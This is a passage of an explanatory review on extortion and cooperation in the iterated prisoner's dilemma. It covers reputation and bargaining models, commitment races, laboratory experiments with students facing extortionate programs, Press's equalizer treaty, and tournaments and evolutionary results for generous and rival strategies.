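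Press and Dyson had a fixed X and a learning Y, and Chen and Fu reversed the roles. In both cases the fixed player gets their way. Chen and Fu also let both players learn, at different speeds, in a simplified dilemma where X responds only to Y's last move. They report that an unbending Y can still bring about fair cooperation, even when he learns quickly, as long as he remains somewhat unbending. Against some fixed unbending strategies in this game, the result depended on where X started, and she could drift into permanent defection instead.

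Chen and Fu also acknowledge that extortion may be hard to detect in real time, and that people who resist it may give up too soon. Dimou and McAvoy (2025) write in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* that researchers still don't fully understand control over payoffs in games where later rounds count for less, or control by players with long memories.

### A reputation for never giving in

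If both players' strategies are fixed, neither can learn from the other. Two extortioners hold each other to an average score of 1. One unfair demand is enough to produce the same result. If Y plays tit-for-tat, which enforces equal scores, and X insists on three times Y's gain, both players average 1.

Players who can change their behaviour will try to outlast each other, and each will want to seem unable to change. Economists first analysed this in Reinhard Selten's chain-store game. A chain has a branch in each of several towns, and in one town after another a rival decides whether to open a shop. A price war costs the chain more than sharing the town does, so it won't fight the last rival. It won't fight any of the earlier ones either, by the same backward reasoning that undermines cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma of known length.

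*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) adds a small doubt about payoffs, in that the rivals think there is a slight chance that the chain prefers to fight. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight the early rivals, because sharing even one town would reveal that it is ordinary, and all the remaining rivals would enter. X is in a similar position if Y suspects that she has "gone to lunch" and left her strategy fixed. She can maintain that suspicion only by leaving χ where it is, since lowering it even once would show Y that she is still adjusting her strategy.

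Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents who each play once. They showed that if the opponents give any positive probability to her always using the strategy she would most like to commit to, and she is patient enough, then in every Nash equilibrium she earns nearly as much as if she really were committed. This is because she can keep using the strategy until they expect it and respond accordingly.

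The theorem helps X less than it seems to. An opponent who plays a prisoner's dilemma only once defects whatever she has committed to, so her commitment can earn her only the mutual-defection payoff. To extort anything, she needs an opponent who keeps playing, and that opponent can build a reputation too. Levin's lecture notes *Bargaining and Reputation* (2006) stress how this differs from games where only one patient player can build a reputation, in which doubt about her tends to determine the outcome. When both can, neither wants to admit to being flexible, because that amounts to admitting defeat.

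### Waiting for the other to give way

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, modelled this kind of standoff. Two players must divide a sum of 1. Each is probably flexible, but may be a stubborn type who always demands a certain share, say 0.7, and rejects anything less. Flexible players imitate the stubborn ones, because a player who reveals he is flexible ends up conceding at once. Each then waits for the other to give in and take the remaining 0.3.

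How quickly the players give in depends on how much they lose by waiting. Suppose each day's delay reduces the value of a settlement by 4%. A player who could get 0.3 by giving in now loses 4% of that, or 0.012, by waiting another day. If his opponent gives in that day, he gets 0.7 instead, a gain of 0.4. The loss equals the expected gain when the opponent has a 3% chance of giving in each day. In equilibrium both players give in at this rate. If one player's rate were higher, the other would rather wait, and if it were lower, the other would concede immediately.

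Half of these standoffs end within 12 days. If each player has a 1% chance of being stubborn, a flexible player holds out for at most 153 days, and anyone who lasts longer is certainly stubborn. On average, a flexible player gets a settlement worth 0.3, which he could have had by conceding on the first day. Two flexible players can together expect 0.6 out of a sum of 1, and the rest is lost through delay.

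When the balancing rates differ, the player with the slower rate is in the weaker position. A flexible player gives in once he is sure that the other is stubborn, so the time by which any flexible player would have conceded must be the same for both. The slower player can reach that point in time only by conceding with some probability at the very start.

The same reasoning applies to X's demand, assuming that whatever terms the players reach last for the rest of the game. Suppose the game has a 99% chance of continuing after each round, and there is a 1% chance that X has gone to lunch with χ = 3 and a 1% chance that Y will never accept less than equal terms. Y loses 0.91 points by refusing for another round, but gains about 109 over the rest of the game if X gives way, so he is indifferent between refusing and accepting when her chance of giving way is 0.83% a round. X loses 2 points by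 holding out for another round and stands to gain 73, so she is indifferent when his chance of giving way is 2.75% a round. Because her rate is slower, she offers equal terms immediately with a probability of 96%, according to Abreu and Gul's formula. She becomes the stronger player only if Y thinks there is at least a 25% chance that she really is at lunch.

Abreu and Gul's general result also favours moderate demands. When there are many kinds of stubborn player to imitate, all very rare, delay almost disappears and the players' shares depend on their patience. Equally patient players each get half, while a player who discounts the future twice as fast as the other gets a third. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in a laboratory experiment and found that people did imitate the stubborn types.

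The model's main weakness is that the players must agree on how likely each is to be stubborn and on what a stubborn player would demand. Suppose X thinks Y puts the chance that she is at lunch at 40%, when he actually puts it at 1%. Each then expects the other to give in, and the standoff can last much longer than the equilibrium predicts. Abreu and Gul also concede that a slight chance of irrationality settles the whole outcome in their theory, though they criticize earlier bargaining theory for letting a slight impatience between offers do the same.

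### Bully and Godfather

*Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) tested how stubbornness and threats work on learning programs. The learners used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns. One learner had no memory of earlier rounds, and the other remembered its own last move. Each played 30,000 rounds against two leader strategies, Bully and Godfather. Bully picks the single action that pays best once the opponent has adapted to it, and never changes. Godfather picks a pair of actions that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves. It plays its half of the pair as long as the opponent plays the other half, and otherwise holds the opponent down to the minimum the opponent can guarantee itself.

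In the prisoner's dilemma, Bully always defects and averaged only 1.2. Godfather, which plays tit-for-tat in this game, averaged 2.95 against the learner that remembered its last move, but 1.38 against the other, which could not connect a punishment with the move that caused it. In a game of chicken with payoffs of 3.5, 3, 1.5 and 1, Bully did best by defecting until the learner backed down. It averaged 3.37, compared with 2.85 or 2.95 for Godfather. An unconditional commitment like Bully's doesn't require the opponent to have a memory, but it works only where backing down is the opponent's best reply.

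The ranking in chicken changes when leaders meet each other. Two Bullies defect forever and get 1 each, while two Godfathers cooperate from the first round and get 3 each.

### Commitment races

Littman and Stone point out that in the game of chicken "there is an incentive to act stupid", since a player who convinces the other that she will never back down gets what she wants. Two clever players will both try this, and each will put off learning from the other until the last possible moment. This is called a commitment race.

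Suppose that whoever commits first wins, as X does if she leaves for lunch before Y has decided anything. Y would then like to have committed earlier to refusing every unequal division, and X would like to have committed before that. Each gains by deciding sooner, when they know less about the other. Knowing more can even hurt a player, because once Y sees that X has fixed χ at 3, his best reply is to accept, and X has a reason to fix it because she can predict this. The danger is that both commit in haste to incompatible demands and then average 1 for the rest of the game.

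Committing quickly helps less than this suggests, because a commitment affects only an opponent who finds out about it before fixing his own strategy. In a repeated game Y learns X's strategy from her moves, which may take ten rounds or many more, and he may have committed himself by then. An early commitment is therefore a gamble. If X commits for all 100 rounds, she gets 373 points if Y accepts and 100 if he never does, against 300 for equal terms. She needs him to accept with a probability above 73%, whereas a ten-round trial of the same demand needed only 31%. So a player who can still back down can try the demand at much lower odds of success, and has less reason to hurry.

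Y can also discourage X from trying to exploit him. X goes to lunch because she expects him to give in once she is gone. If his policy is to refuse unequal terms even when she can no longer change them, and she foresees this, she gains nothing by leaving. But his policy is itself a commitment, and if she left without considering his response, refusing leaves him worse off than giving in. The policy protects him against opponents who look ahead, but the race to commit favors those who don't.

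A player can commit to a rule that depends on what the other player does, as Godfather does, instead of to a fixed demand. Y might also refuse only some of the time, and more often the worse the offer, so that X never gains by asking for more and they don't lose everything when they disagree. Rules like these prevent a standoff only if there is some division both players would accept. If each refuses anything less than a fair division, they are in a standoff as soon as they disagree about what is fair.

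## Experiments with people facing extortionate programs

People who meet an extortionate strategy may refuse to cooperate because they hope for better terms or resent earning less than the extortioner. They may also fail to notice that cooperating would earn them more. Most experiments on this question have used a computer program as the extortioner, with a fixed strategy that doesn't change however the person plays.

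### Sixty rounds against an unidentified opponent

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg with four programs. Each student played 60 rounds and earned €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 or nothing per round, a tenth of the usual payoffs. The students knew only that there would be many rounds. The experimenters did not say whether the opponent was a person or a computer, but each session had six students, so they could easily have thought they were playing each other.

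Two of the programs were extortionate, with χ = 3 and χ = 1.5. The harsher one cooperated with probability 9/13 after mutual cooperation and 7/13 after only the student had cooperated, and never after the student had defected. This is the χ = 3 strategy worked out earlier, with a divisor of 13 instead of 26. The other two programs were generous. Whenever the scores fell short of 3, the strong version's score fell short by three times as much as the student's, and the mild version's by one and a half times as much.

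The table gives average scores in points, each worth ten cents. Two of the students' averages come from their total earnings, and the two marked "about" follow from the relation that the program enforced.

| Program | Students | Program's average | Students' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate, χ = 3 | 16 | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| Extortionate, χ = 1.5 | 14 | 2.08 | about 1.7 |
| Mildly generous | 14 | 2.35 | about 2.6 |
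| Strongly generous | 16 | 2.37 | 2.80 |

The extortionate programs outscored their opponents, as they are mathematically guaranteed to, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. Students cooperated in only 34.2% of rounds against extortionate programs, compared with 67.7% against generous ones. Their cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53.0% in the first ten rounds to 76.0% in the last ten. With the extortionate programs it rose from 30.3% to 39.7%, which could be due to chance. A third of the students facing extortion never cooperated in the last ten rounds, compared with one in thirty of those facing generosity.

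Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as costly punishment. A student who cooperated 10% less against the χ = 3 program lost 0.11 points a round and reduced the program's score by 0.29. The researchers note that this ratio, about 2.6, is close to the ratios in experiments where people pay to punish others. However, the χ = 3 relation more or less fixes the ratio, so a student who was confused rather than angry would have produced much the same figure.

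They also considered whether 60 rounds were too few for the students to learn that cooperating raised their scores. They doubted this, because the generous programs were just as complex and offered similar rewards for cooperating. The rewards were indeed similar, since moving from constant defection to constant cooperation raises a student's average by 0.91 points against the χ = 3 program and by 0.77 against the strongly generous one. But students could discover this reward much more easily against the generous program, which always cooperated after the student had cooperated, and cooperated unprompted after 36% of mutual defections. The extortionate program never cooperated unprompted. A student stuck in mutual defection had to give up a point to try cooperating, and the program then defected again in 6 cases out of 13. Slow learning may therefore explain part of the gap.

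The students' refusals to cooperate probably had more than one cause. More than half the students said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. Across all four programs, they cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. People with this habit will cooperate little with a program that often defects, even if they have never compared their score with the program's and aren't trying to change its behaviour.

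McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, re-analysed the data and concluded that selfish learning alone cannot explain what people do when earning more means accepting an unfair result. Their selfish learner is a naive learner who always knows which small changes of strategy would earn more. The students had to judge this from partly random replies, so some could have departed from the model without caring about fairness.

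### Five hundred rounds against a known computer

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, used the same χ = 3 and strongly generous programs with 256 students at Zhejiang University in China. Games ran for at least 60 or 500 rounds, and each round after that had a one in ten chance of being the last. The researchers told half the students that they would play a fixed computer program, and the other half only that they would play "a fixed opponent". Each program faced 32 students in each of the four combinations of game length and instructions.

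| Rounds | What the students knew | Program that earned more | Cooperation with the extortioner over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | fixed opponent | generous | no clear trend |
| 60 | fixed computer program | no clear difference | no clear trend |
| 500 | fixed opponent | generous | fell |
| 500 | fixed computer program | extortionate | rose |

In the long game in which students knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points and the generous one 2.26. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015), the same team's earlier account of this condition, reports that the students averaged 1.70 against extortion and 2.75 against generosity. The students cooperated about equally with both programs, in 68.4% of rounds with the extortionate one and 64.5% with the generous one. Their cooperation with the extortionate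 program rose from 56.3% in the first hundred rounds to 75.7% in the last hundred. Over the last 60 rounds, that program averaged 3.13 points, more than it would have earned from constant mutual cooperation.

The generous program scored about the same as in the 2014 experiment, but the extortionate program scored a full point more. The two groups of students differed in many ways, and Wang and colleagues also gave theirs pen and paper to record every round. These differences are unlikely to explain the reversal, because the 60-round game against an unidentified opponent nearly replicated the German experiment and again favoured generosity. Extortion came out ahead only when the game was longer and the students were also told about the computer.

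The longer, 500-round game gave students time to find out that cooperating earned them more. But against an unidentified opponent, they cooperated less with the extortioner as the game went on. If they had only needed more practice, cooperation should have risen.

The effect of telling the students about the computer is harder to interpret, because they learned both that there was no person to resent and that refusing could not change the other side's strategy. Wang and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, since people demand less fairness from a machine. The second also fits. The earlier break-even calculation implies that ten rounds of refusal in a 500-round game are worthwhile if the chance that X will switch to equal terms is above about 2%, and against a fixed program that chance is zero. The experiment included neither a computer that could adapt nor a person bound to a fixed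 strategy, so its data cannot separate the two explanations. Wang and colleagues ask whether people would treat a human with a fixed strategy as they treat a computer.

Behavior in the long game against an unidentified opponent counts against strategy as the main reason for refusing. Someone who refuses in order to get better terms should lose hope and start cooperating after a few hundred rounds without improvement, but players cooperated less as the game went on. This is only suggestive, because a player who sees a mixture of cooperation and defection may not notice that the program's underlying probabilities have stayed the same.

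The extra cooperation in Xu and colleagues came mainly from much less retaliation. Students who knew that they faced a computer cooperated 78.5% of the time after the extortioner had cooperated, about the same as the German students' 81.1% across all four programs. After it had defected, they still cooperated 60.8% of the time, compared with 22.0% in Germany. One would expect this difference whether retaliation had been a tactic or an expression of annoyance.

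### Extortioners who can replace their partners

People can also be the extortioners. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, had 167 students play 60 rounds in groups, again without telling them how many rounds there would be. One student in each group, the "double player", played a separate prisoner's dilemma against each of two partners. Seventeen groups had only these three students. In the other 29, a fourth student waited and earned nothing, and after every ten rounds the double player could swap one of the partners for the waiting student. All the students knew these rules and saw every move in their group.

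Without the option to swap, double players earned 20.7 cents per game and their partners earned 18.8. With the option, double players earned 24.3 cents and their partners earned 19.4. That last figure excludes rounds in which a partner waited and earned nothing.

The researchers counted a double player as an extortioner if she cooperated at least 10% less than her partners and the more cooperative partner earned more than the less cooperative one. By this test, the 17 groups without swaps had 1 extortioner and the 29 groups with swaps had 13. Those 13 cooperated in 37.1% of rounds and earned 27.1 cents, while their partners cooperated in 59.2% and earned 16.1 cents. Nobody had given these students an extortion factor, but the averages imply one of about 2.8, close to that of the harsher program in 2014. In the other 16 groups with swaps, double players and partners all cooperated in 51.9%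 of rounds and earned 22.1 cents.

The option to swap made refusal much less effective, because the double player could continue with someone else while the partner got nothing. Partners who cooperated in half their rounds or fewer lost their place 51.3% of the time, compared with 17.4% for the rest. Only a few partners tried to resist an extortioner, and most of those were soon waiting. Their questionnaire answers suggest that many regretted resisting.

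The difference between 1 in 17 and 13 in 29 is good evidence that the option encouraged extortion. The extortioners' lead of 5 cents over the other double players is weaker evidence that extortion increased earnings, because the test picks out people who cooperated less than their partners, and some of them may have had unusually patient partners.

Explicit threats seem to work too. *Peer effects on compliance with extortive requests* describes an earlier experiment in which one player demanded money from another and could punish a refusal. In theory, the first player should never punish and the second should refuse every demand. But most targets complied, and the players making demands punished more often and more severely as they gained experience.

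### A bonus for finishing ahead

*Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019) studied players who had equal power, but some had a reason to outscore their partner. In the experiment, 102 biology students in Kiel played in pairs for 49 rounds, with the same payoffs in cents as before. Fifteen pairs played an ordinary game. In 18 pairs, one student, chosen at random, would get an extra €10 for finishing at least 10% ahead of the other, and both knew who it was. In another 18 pairs, either student could win the €10 this way.

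| Bonus | Cooperation | Rounds of mutual defection | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 24% | 23.1 cents |
| One named player can win it | 35% | 46% | 18.9 cents |
| Either player can win it | 35% | 45% | 19.0 cents |

Ten of the 18 students named for the bonus won it. Becks and Milinski then looked for players in both bonus conditions who behaved like extortioners, and found 19. Their partners earned more by cooperating more, but the extortioners gained even more from it. The partners often defected in protest, which left the extortioners earning less from the game itself than generous players did in the ordinary pairs, and only the bonus put the extortioners ahead. Even so, the extortioners didn't become more cooperative. Where one player was named for the bonus, they returned their partners' cooperation less often in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30.

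They had a clear financial reason to hold firm. A player who went from the average of 18.9 cents to the 30 cents of full cooperation would gain about €5.40 over the whole game but lose a €10 bonus. For most of these players, equal terms were worth less than winning, so their opponents could put little pressure on them by refusing.

The way Becks and Milinski chose their extortioners may also make these players look more stubborn than they were. A player counted as an extortioner only if she finished at least 10% ahead, so anyone who began by extorting and then gave in to her partner's protests would probably have been excluded. Eight of the 18 named students did not win the bonus, and some of them may have given in because their partners refused to be extorted. Becks and Milinski also acknowledge that the play they observed was not strict extortion in Press and Dyson's sense, since the relation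 between the scores was only approximate.

### Refusing to get better terms, and refusing out of dislike

Someone who dislikes unfairness may refuse even when refusing is pointless as a strategy, because the opponent cannot change or the game is nearly over. But they should mind the unfairness less if nobody receives the money the other side earns.

D'Arcangelo and colleagues nearly removed the strategic motive. They had 112 students play a trust game, which resembles a prisoner's dilemma except that the first player does best to cooperate if the second does. First players met a randomly chosen second player each round, so refusing one of them did little to improve their own later terms. In one version, first players could see how often their opponent had cooperated so far. None insisted on full cooperation, and the most common rule was to cooperate with anyone who had cooperated at least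 half the time. About a fifth accepted a rate as low as one in four, at which they gained nothing by cooperating. When the students chose their moves round by round, 34% of second players in this version earned more than the mutual-cooperation payoff, compared with none when first players saw only their opponent's last move.

People are less tolerant in ultimatum games, where the share who accept the worst offers rarely exceeds 10%. So dislike of unfairness seems to have been fairly weak in this trust game, though the unequal roles may have made unequal earnings easier to accept.

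A cleaner test would use one χ = 3 program throughout and separately vary the two factors that the Chinese experiment mixed together. Some students would learn, truthfully, that the program lowers its demand if they defect often enough in the first thirty rounds, and others that it never changes. The program's earnings would go either to another student or to nobody. The table shows which motive gives a player reason to refuse in each case.

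| | Nobody receives the program's earnings | Another student receives them |
|---|---|---|
| **The program never changes** | neither | dislike of unfairness |
| **The program can lower its demand** | strategy | both |

The comparison would cover only the first thirty rounds, when the program plays the same way in all four cases. The experimenters would tell everyone what constant cooperation and constant defection earn, so that slow learning would not be mistaken for refusal. Any refusal left in the top left cell would then be mostly habit. The experimenters could also ask the students every ten rounds how likely they thought the program was to change. If refusal is strategic, the students who hold out should be those who expect a change, and they should give in once they stop expecting it.

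## How two players can reach and enforce equal terms

Two players who both prefer an equal split to a standoff still need a way to enforce it. In Press and Dyson's exchange with Poundstone, Press proposed a treaty that uses equalizers, strategies that fix an opponent's average score. Each player fixes the other's score at 3, the payoff each gets when both cooperate. If either player's score falls, that player may lower the other's by the same amount for the same length of time, and must then restore it.

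### Press's treaty in numbers

X can keep her side of the treaty with the strategy (1, 2/3, 1/2, 1/3). Suppose Y always defects. X then cooperates in half the rounds. Y gets 5 points in those rounds and 1 point in the others, an average of 3, while X gets 0 and 1, an average of 0.5. If she wants to hold Y's average at 2 instead, she can switch to (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3).

| X's strategy | Y's average | X's average if Y always cooperates | X's average if Y tosses a coin | X's average if Y always defects |
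|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2/3, 1/2, 1/3) | 3 | 3.00 | 1.93 | 0.50 |
| (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) | 2 | 3.67 | 2.36 | 0.75 |

Without the punishment clause, Y gains almost nothing by breaking the treaty. If he defects for 100 rounds, he collects about 303 points instead of 300, because X's cooperation takes a few rounds to fall, and he loses the extra 3 points if the players go back to cooperating. But X collects only about 49. Y could also play the χ = 3 extortionate strategy, which would still give him 3 points per round but leave her with 1.67. The treaty needs punishment because Y would otherwise have no selfish reason to keep it or break it.

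X lost about 250 points, or 2.5 a round, because Y defected for 100 rounds. Under Press's rule, she is entitled to take 2.5 points a round from Y over the next 100 rounds, but no equalizer can push his score below 1 a round, so she can take at most 2. To take the full 250 points, she needs to hold his score at 1 for 125 rounds, or at 2 for 250 rounds. If Y expects her to do this, he has a good reason not to defect.

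X can punish Y without lowering her own score as long as Y keeps his side of the treaty, because his equalizer holds her score at 3 while hers holds his at 2. If he goes on defecting, she gets only 0.75. He may also treat her punishment as a breach and lower her score in return. Nobody in the game can rule on who broke the treaty first, and if each player ends up holding the other's score at 1, they are back in a standoff.

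### Is there time to negotiate?

Press thought the treaty would allow careful negotiation, and he called the result "a world in which diplomacy trumps conflict." Two players who use tit-for-tat react to each other move by move, so they cannot stop to think without permanently losing points. Under the treaty, he said, a player can never change her own score by acting alone and can always penalise the other later.

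His claim is true when the opponent keeps the treaty. X can then lower Y's score to 2 for a while to signal an objection, and lose nothing herself. But if Y has stopped cooperating and X spends fifty rounds considering her response, she loses 125 points and he loses none. If she had been playing tit-for-tat, both would have averaged about 1 point per round, instead of the 0.5 she got, and his lower score would have given him a reason to stop defecting.

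Mistakes make it harder to detect a breach. Press wrote that a fall in one player's score "can only mean that you are mischievously violating the treaty", but this isn't true if players sometimes make the wrong move. If both use (1, 2/3, 1/2, 1/3) and Y defects once by accident, X loses 6 points on average before steady cooperation resumes, and Y loses nothing. If each player makes a mistake in 1% of moves, both average about 2.94, much better than the 2.25 that two error-prone tit-for-tat players get. However, X has to accept a small shortfall as normal.

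X also has to tell accidents from cheating. In 100 rounds of cooperation, an honest Y who makes mistakes at this rate defects without provocation about once, and a Y who adds two deliberate defections does so about three times. But an honest Y has an 8% chance of defecting at least three times, so X would need several hundred rounds to be reasonably sure whether Y is cheating. A Y who cares only about his own points gains nothing from such cheating, but one who wants to finish ahead of X does.

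The players also have to reach the agreement. While both cooperate, X learns only that Y cooperates after mutual cooperation. She cannot tell whether he is following the treaty or cooperating unconditionally until one of them defects. She could find out by defecting herself, but that would break the treaty.

The mathematician Ethan Akin described a way round this in a 2021 letter to the science review Inference. In a very long game the early rounds hardly affect the average score, so players can use them to learn about each other. Each player estimates the other's strategy from the other's moves and adjusts their own. The other notices the change and responds, and eventually both commit to a strategy. Akin calls this "a kind of negotiation without communication" and thinks it is what Press means by a theory of mind. In a game of a hundred rounds, though, the early rounds are a large part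 of the total, so the points players lose while learning have a greater effect on their average scores.

### Making cooperation the opponent's best choice

X can avoid much of this if her ordinary play already lowers Y's score when he defects. She can use a generous zero-determinant strategy, which keeps her shortfall from 3 at a fixed multiple of his. Y then gets 3 only if X does too, and otherwise her score falls further below 3 than his.

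Chen and Fu's unbending strategy (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) is of this type, with a multiple of 2. So were the generous programs in the experiments with students. If Y always defects against the unbending strategy, he averages 1.89 and X averages 0.78. If he always cooperates, both get 3, so he has a reason to cooperate even if he knows nothing about treaties or X's intentions.

In *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Akin (2012) worked out which memory-one strategies have this property in general. He calls a strategy good if its player always cooperates after mutual cooperation and the opponent can average 3 or more only when both average exactly 3. A weaker condition is that the opponent can never average more than 3. Two players who meet the weaker condition and open by cooperating are in a Nash equilibrium, but one of them may be able to lower the other's payoff without lowering his own.

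Akin proved that a cooperative X need only check two simple ways Y could try to exploit her. He can defect in every round, or he can defect once, cooperate until she has forgiven him, and then defect again. Let p₂, p₃ and p₄ be X's chances of cooperating after she alone cooperated, after she alone defected, and after both defected.

If Y always defects, he gets 5 points when X cooperates and 1 when she doesn't, so he averages less than 3 if she cooperates in fewer than half the rounds. This happens when p₂ + p₄ is less than 1. If Y defects only once, he gains 2 points immediately. With probability 1 − p₂, X then defects for an average of 1/p₃ rounds, and Y loses 3 points in each. On average, he loses more than he gains when p₂ + ⅔p₃ is less than 1.

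| X's strategy | p₂ + p₄ | p₂ + ⅔p₃ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press's treaty (1, 2/3, 1/2, 1/3) | 1 | 1 | Y always gets 3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | Y can get 3 by always defecting |
| Tit-for-tat (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.67 | good |
| Generous zero-determinant (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) | 0.38 | 0.79 | good |
| Generous tit-for-tat (1, 0.3, 1, 0.3) | 0.60 | 0.97 | good |
| Too generous (1, 0.4, 1, 0.4) | 0.80 | 1.07 | Y can get 3.08 |

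The equation for X's changes in cooperation shows why the two tests are enough, even against an opponent with a long memory. If X always cooperates after mutual cooperation, the equation becomes (1 − p₂)f₂ = p₃f₃ + p₄f₄, where f₂, f₃ and f₄ are the shares of rounds in which X alone cooperated, X alone defected, and both defected. Y's average exceeds 3 by 2f₂ − 3f₃ − 2f₄. Replacing f₂ by its value from the first equation gives

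f₃(2p₃/(1 − p₂) − 3) + f₄(2p₄/(1 − p₂) − 2).

If X's strategy passes both tests, both brackets are negative. Y therefore averages less than 3 unless f₃ and f₄ are both zero. In that case f₂ is also zero, and both players always cooperate.

A good strategy can still let X profit from Y's mistakes. Suppose X plays grim, (1, 0, 0, 0), and Y defects once and then cooperates to make amends. X never cooperates again, so X gets 5 a round and Y gets 0. A generous zero-determinant strategy prevents this, because if either player's score falls below 3, so does the other's.

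### Partners and rivals

*Partners or rivals?* (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund, 2015) compares two aims a player might have. A partner strategy lets both players share the full gains from cooperation equally, and lowers the opponent's payoff if he tries for more. Akin calls these strategies "good". A competitive strategy, which later papers call a rival, never scores less than its opponent. Extortionate strategies and permanent defection are both rivals.

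The two aims conflict when X meets an extortioner. Chen and Fu's strategy, a partner, scores 1.40 against a χ = 3 extortioner, which scores 2.20. A rival never scores less than its opponent, but it cannot score above 1 against this extortioner, because the extortioner never scores less than its opponent either.

In his letter, Akin asks whose threat is stronger when one player makes an extortionate demand and the other plays a generous good strategy. Press thinks the extortioner's is. Akin thinks the generous player's threat is more credible, because she cannot get a payoff of 3 by submitting, whereas both players get 3 if the extortioner gives way.

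The break-even calculation for a 100-round game gives some support to each. Suppose X again demands χ = 3, and Y answers with the generous strategy for ten rounds instead of defecting outright. Y now loses 0.51 points a round by holding out, instead of 0.91, so he should hold out if the chance that X switches to equal terms exceeds about 5%, down from 9%. But X now loses only 0.80 points a round compared with equal terms, instead of 2, so she should hold out if the chance that Y gives in exceeds 12%, down from 31%. Y can keep up the gentler refusal for longer, as Akin argues, but it puts less pressure on X.

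### Friendly rivals

Tit-for-tat is both a partner and a rival as long as nobody makes a mistake. Once mistakes are possible, no memory-one strategy can be both. A partner has to forgive an accidental defection and a rival has to punish a deliberate one, but a memory-one strategy uses only the previous round, where the two kinds of defection look the same.

Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, searched for deterministic strategies with longer memories. They required that two copies of a strategy keep cooperating when mistakes are very rare, and that no opponent ever outscore it. Eight of the 65,536 such strategies that remember two rounds meet both requirements. About seven trillion of those that remember three rounds do, or roughly one in 2.6 million.

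One of these strategies, CAPRI, follows five rules. It cooperates after mutual cooperation. If it has defected by mistake, it accepts one round of punishment and keeps cooperating. If the opponent breaks off mutual cooperation, CAPRI defects once and then forgives. If either player cooperates after mutual defection, CAPRI cooperates to restore mutual cooperation. In all other cases it defects.

Suppose two CAPRI players are cooperating and Y defects by accident. Y gets 5 and X gets 0. In the next round X defects and Y cooperates, so the payoffs are reversed, and then both cooperate again. Each has earned 5 points in two rounds instead of 6. Under Press's treaty, X loses 6 points from the same mistake.

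The third round of memory stops Y from abusing this forgiveness. If CAPRI remembered only two rounds, Y could defect, be punished by X, and then defect again. X would remember only her own defection and his later one, so she would take his second defection as punishment for a mistake of her own and accept it. Y could do this repeatedly and finish ahead.

Murase and Baek point out that a friendly rival can announce its strategy in public, because an opponent who knows it still cannot outscore it. Announcing it also helps, because the opponent's best reply is to play the same way. If the opponent believes the announcement, this would remove much of the difficulty of starting Press's treaty. CAPRI's rules also don't depend on the exact payoffs, whereas the probabilities in a zero-determinant strategy do. But against a player who insists on χ = 3, CAPRI averages 1, the same as plain refusal.

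### Tournaments

In 2012 Stewart and Plotkin ran a tournament that matched the new strategies against the old ones. A generous zero-determinant strategy with a multiple of 2 had the highest total score. An extortioner with χ = 2 won many of its matches but scored much less overall, as extortioners later did in Knight and colleagues' tournament. A generous player can never outscore an opponent, but she scores 3 points a round with anyone willing to cooperate.

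The tournament had only 19 entrants, and *Overview of strategies*, part of the documentation for the Axelrod tournament software, notes that the published details are unclear. Results like these also depend on the tournament's design. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reanalysed Axelrod's first tournament and found that tit-for-tat's success depended on the format, the payoffs and the criterion for winning.

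Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran about 45,600 tournaments for *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*. For each set of four tournaments, they drew between 3 and 195 entrants at random from a collection of 195 strategies. They also varied the length of the matches and the frequency of mistakes. No strategy did well everywhere. Earlier tournament winners were no longer among the top performers, and zero-determinant strategies typically did poorly.

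The most successful strategies rarely defected first when matches were long or free of mistakes. They retaliated in short matches and forgave more when there were mistakes. They were also slightly envious, although Axelrod had advised against envy altogether. They cooperated about as often as the other entrants did on average, which limits what one can recommend to a player who doesn't yet know whom she will face.

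### Evolving populations

In an evolving population, unlike a tournament with a fixed list of entrants, a strategy's success changes the opponents it will meet. Dyson concluded from the 2012 tournament that the strategy best for total score is worst for evolution, because the extortioner won so many matches. Population models suggest the opposite, except when the population is very small.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call a strategy evolutionarily robust if no mutant is more likely to replace it than it would be by chance alone. When payoff differences only weakly affect which strategies players copy, a generous zero-determinant strategy is robust if its multiple is at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1), where N is the number of players. The limit is 1.25 for three players, 1.73 for ten and 1.97 for a hundred. It is lower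 in small groups because each opponent a player lets get ahead is a larger share of that player's competition.

Stewart and Plotkin also simulated populations of 100 that began with extortionate strategies. When mutants could use any zero-determinant strategy, the populations moved from extortion to generosity. When mutants could use any memory-one strategy, all but very small populations spent over a hundred times longer near the robust generous strategies than expected by chance.

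CAPRI also did well in Murase and Baek's simulations, where it was the most common single strategy across almost the whole range of population sizes, payoffs and error rates they tried. Its competition was fairly weak, though, since the other mutants in that comparison could respond only to the opponent's last move.

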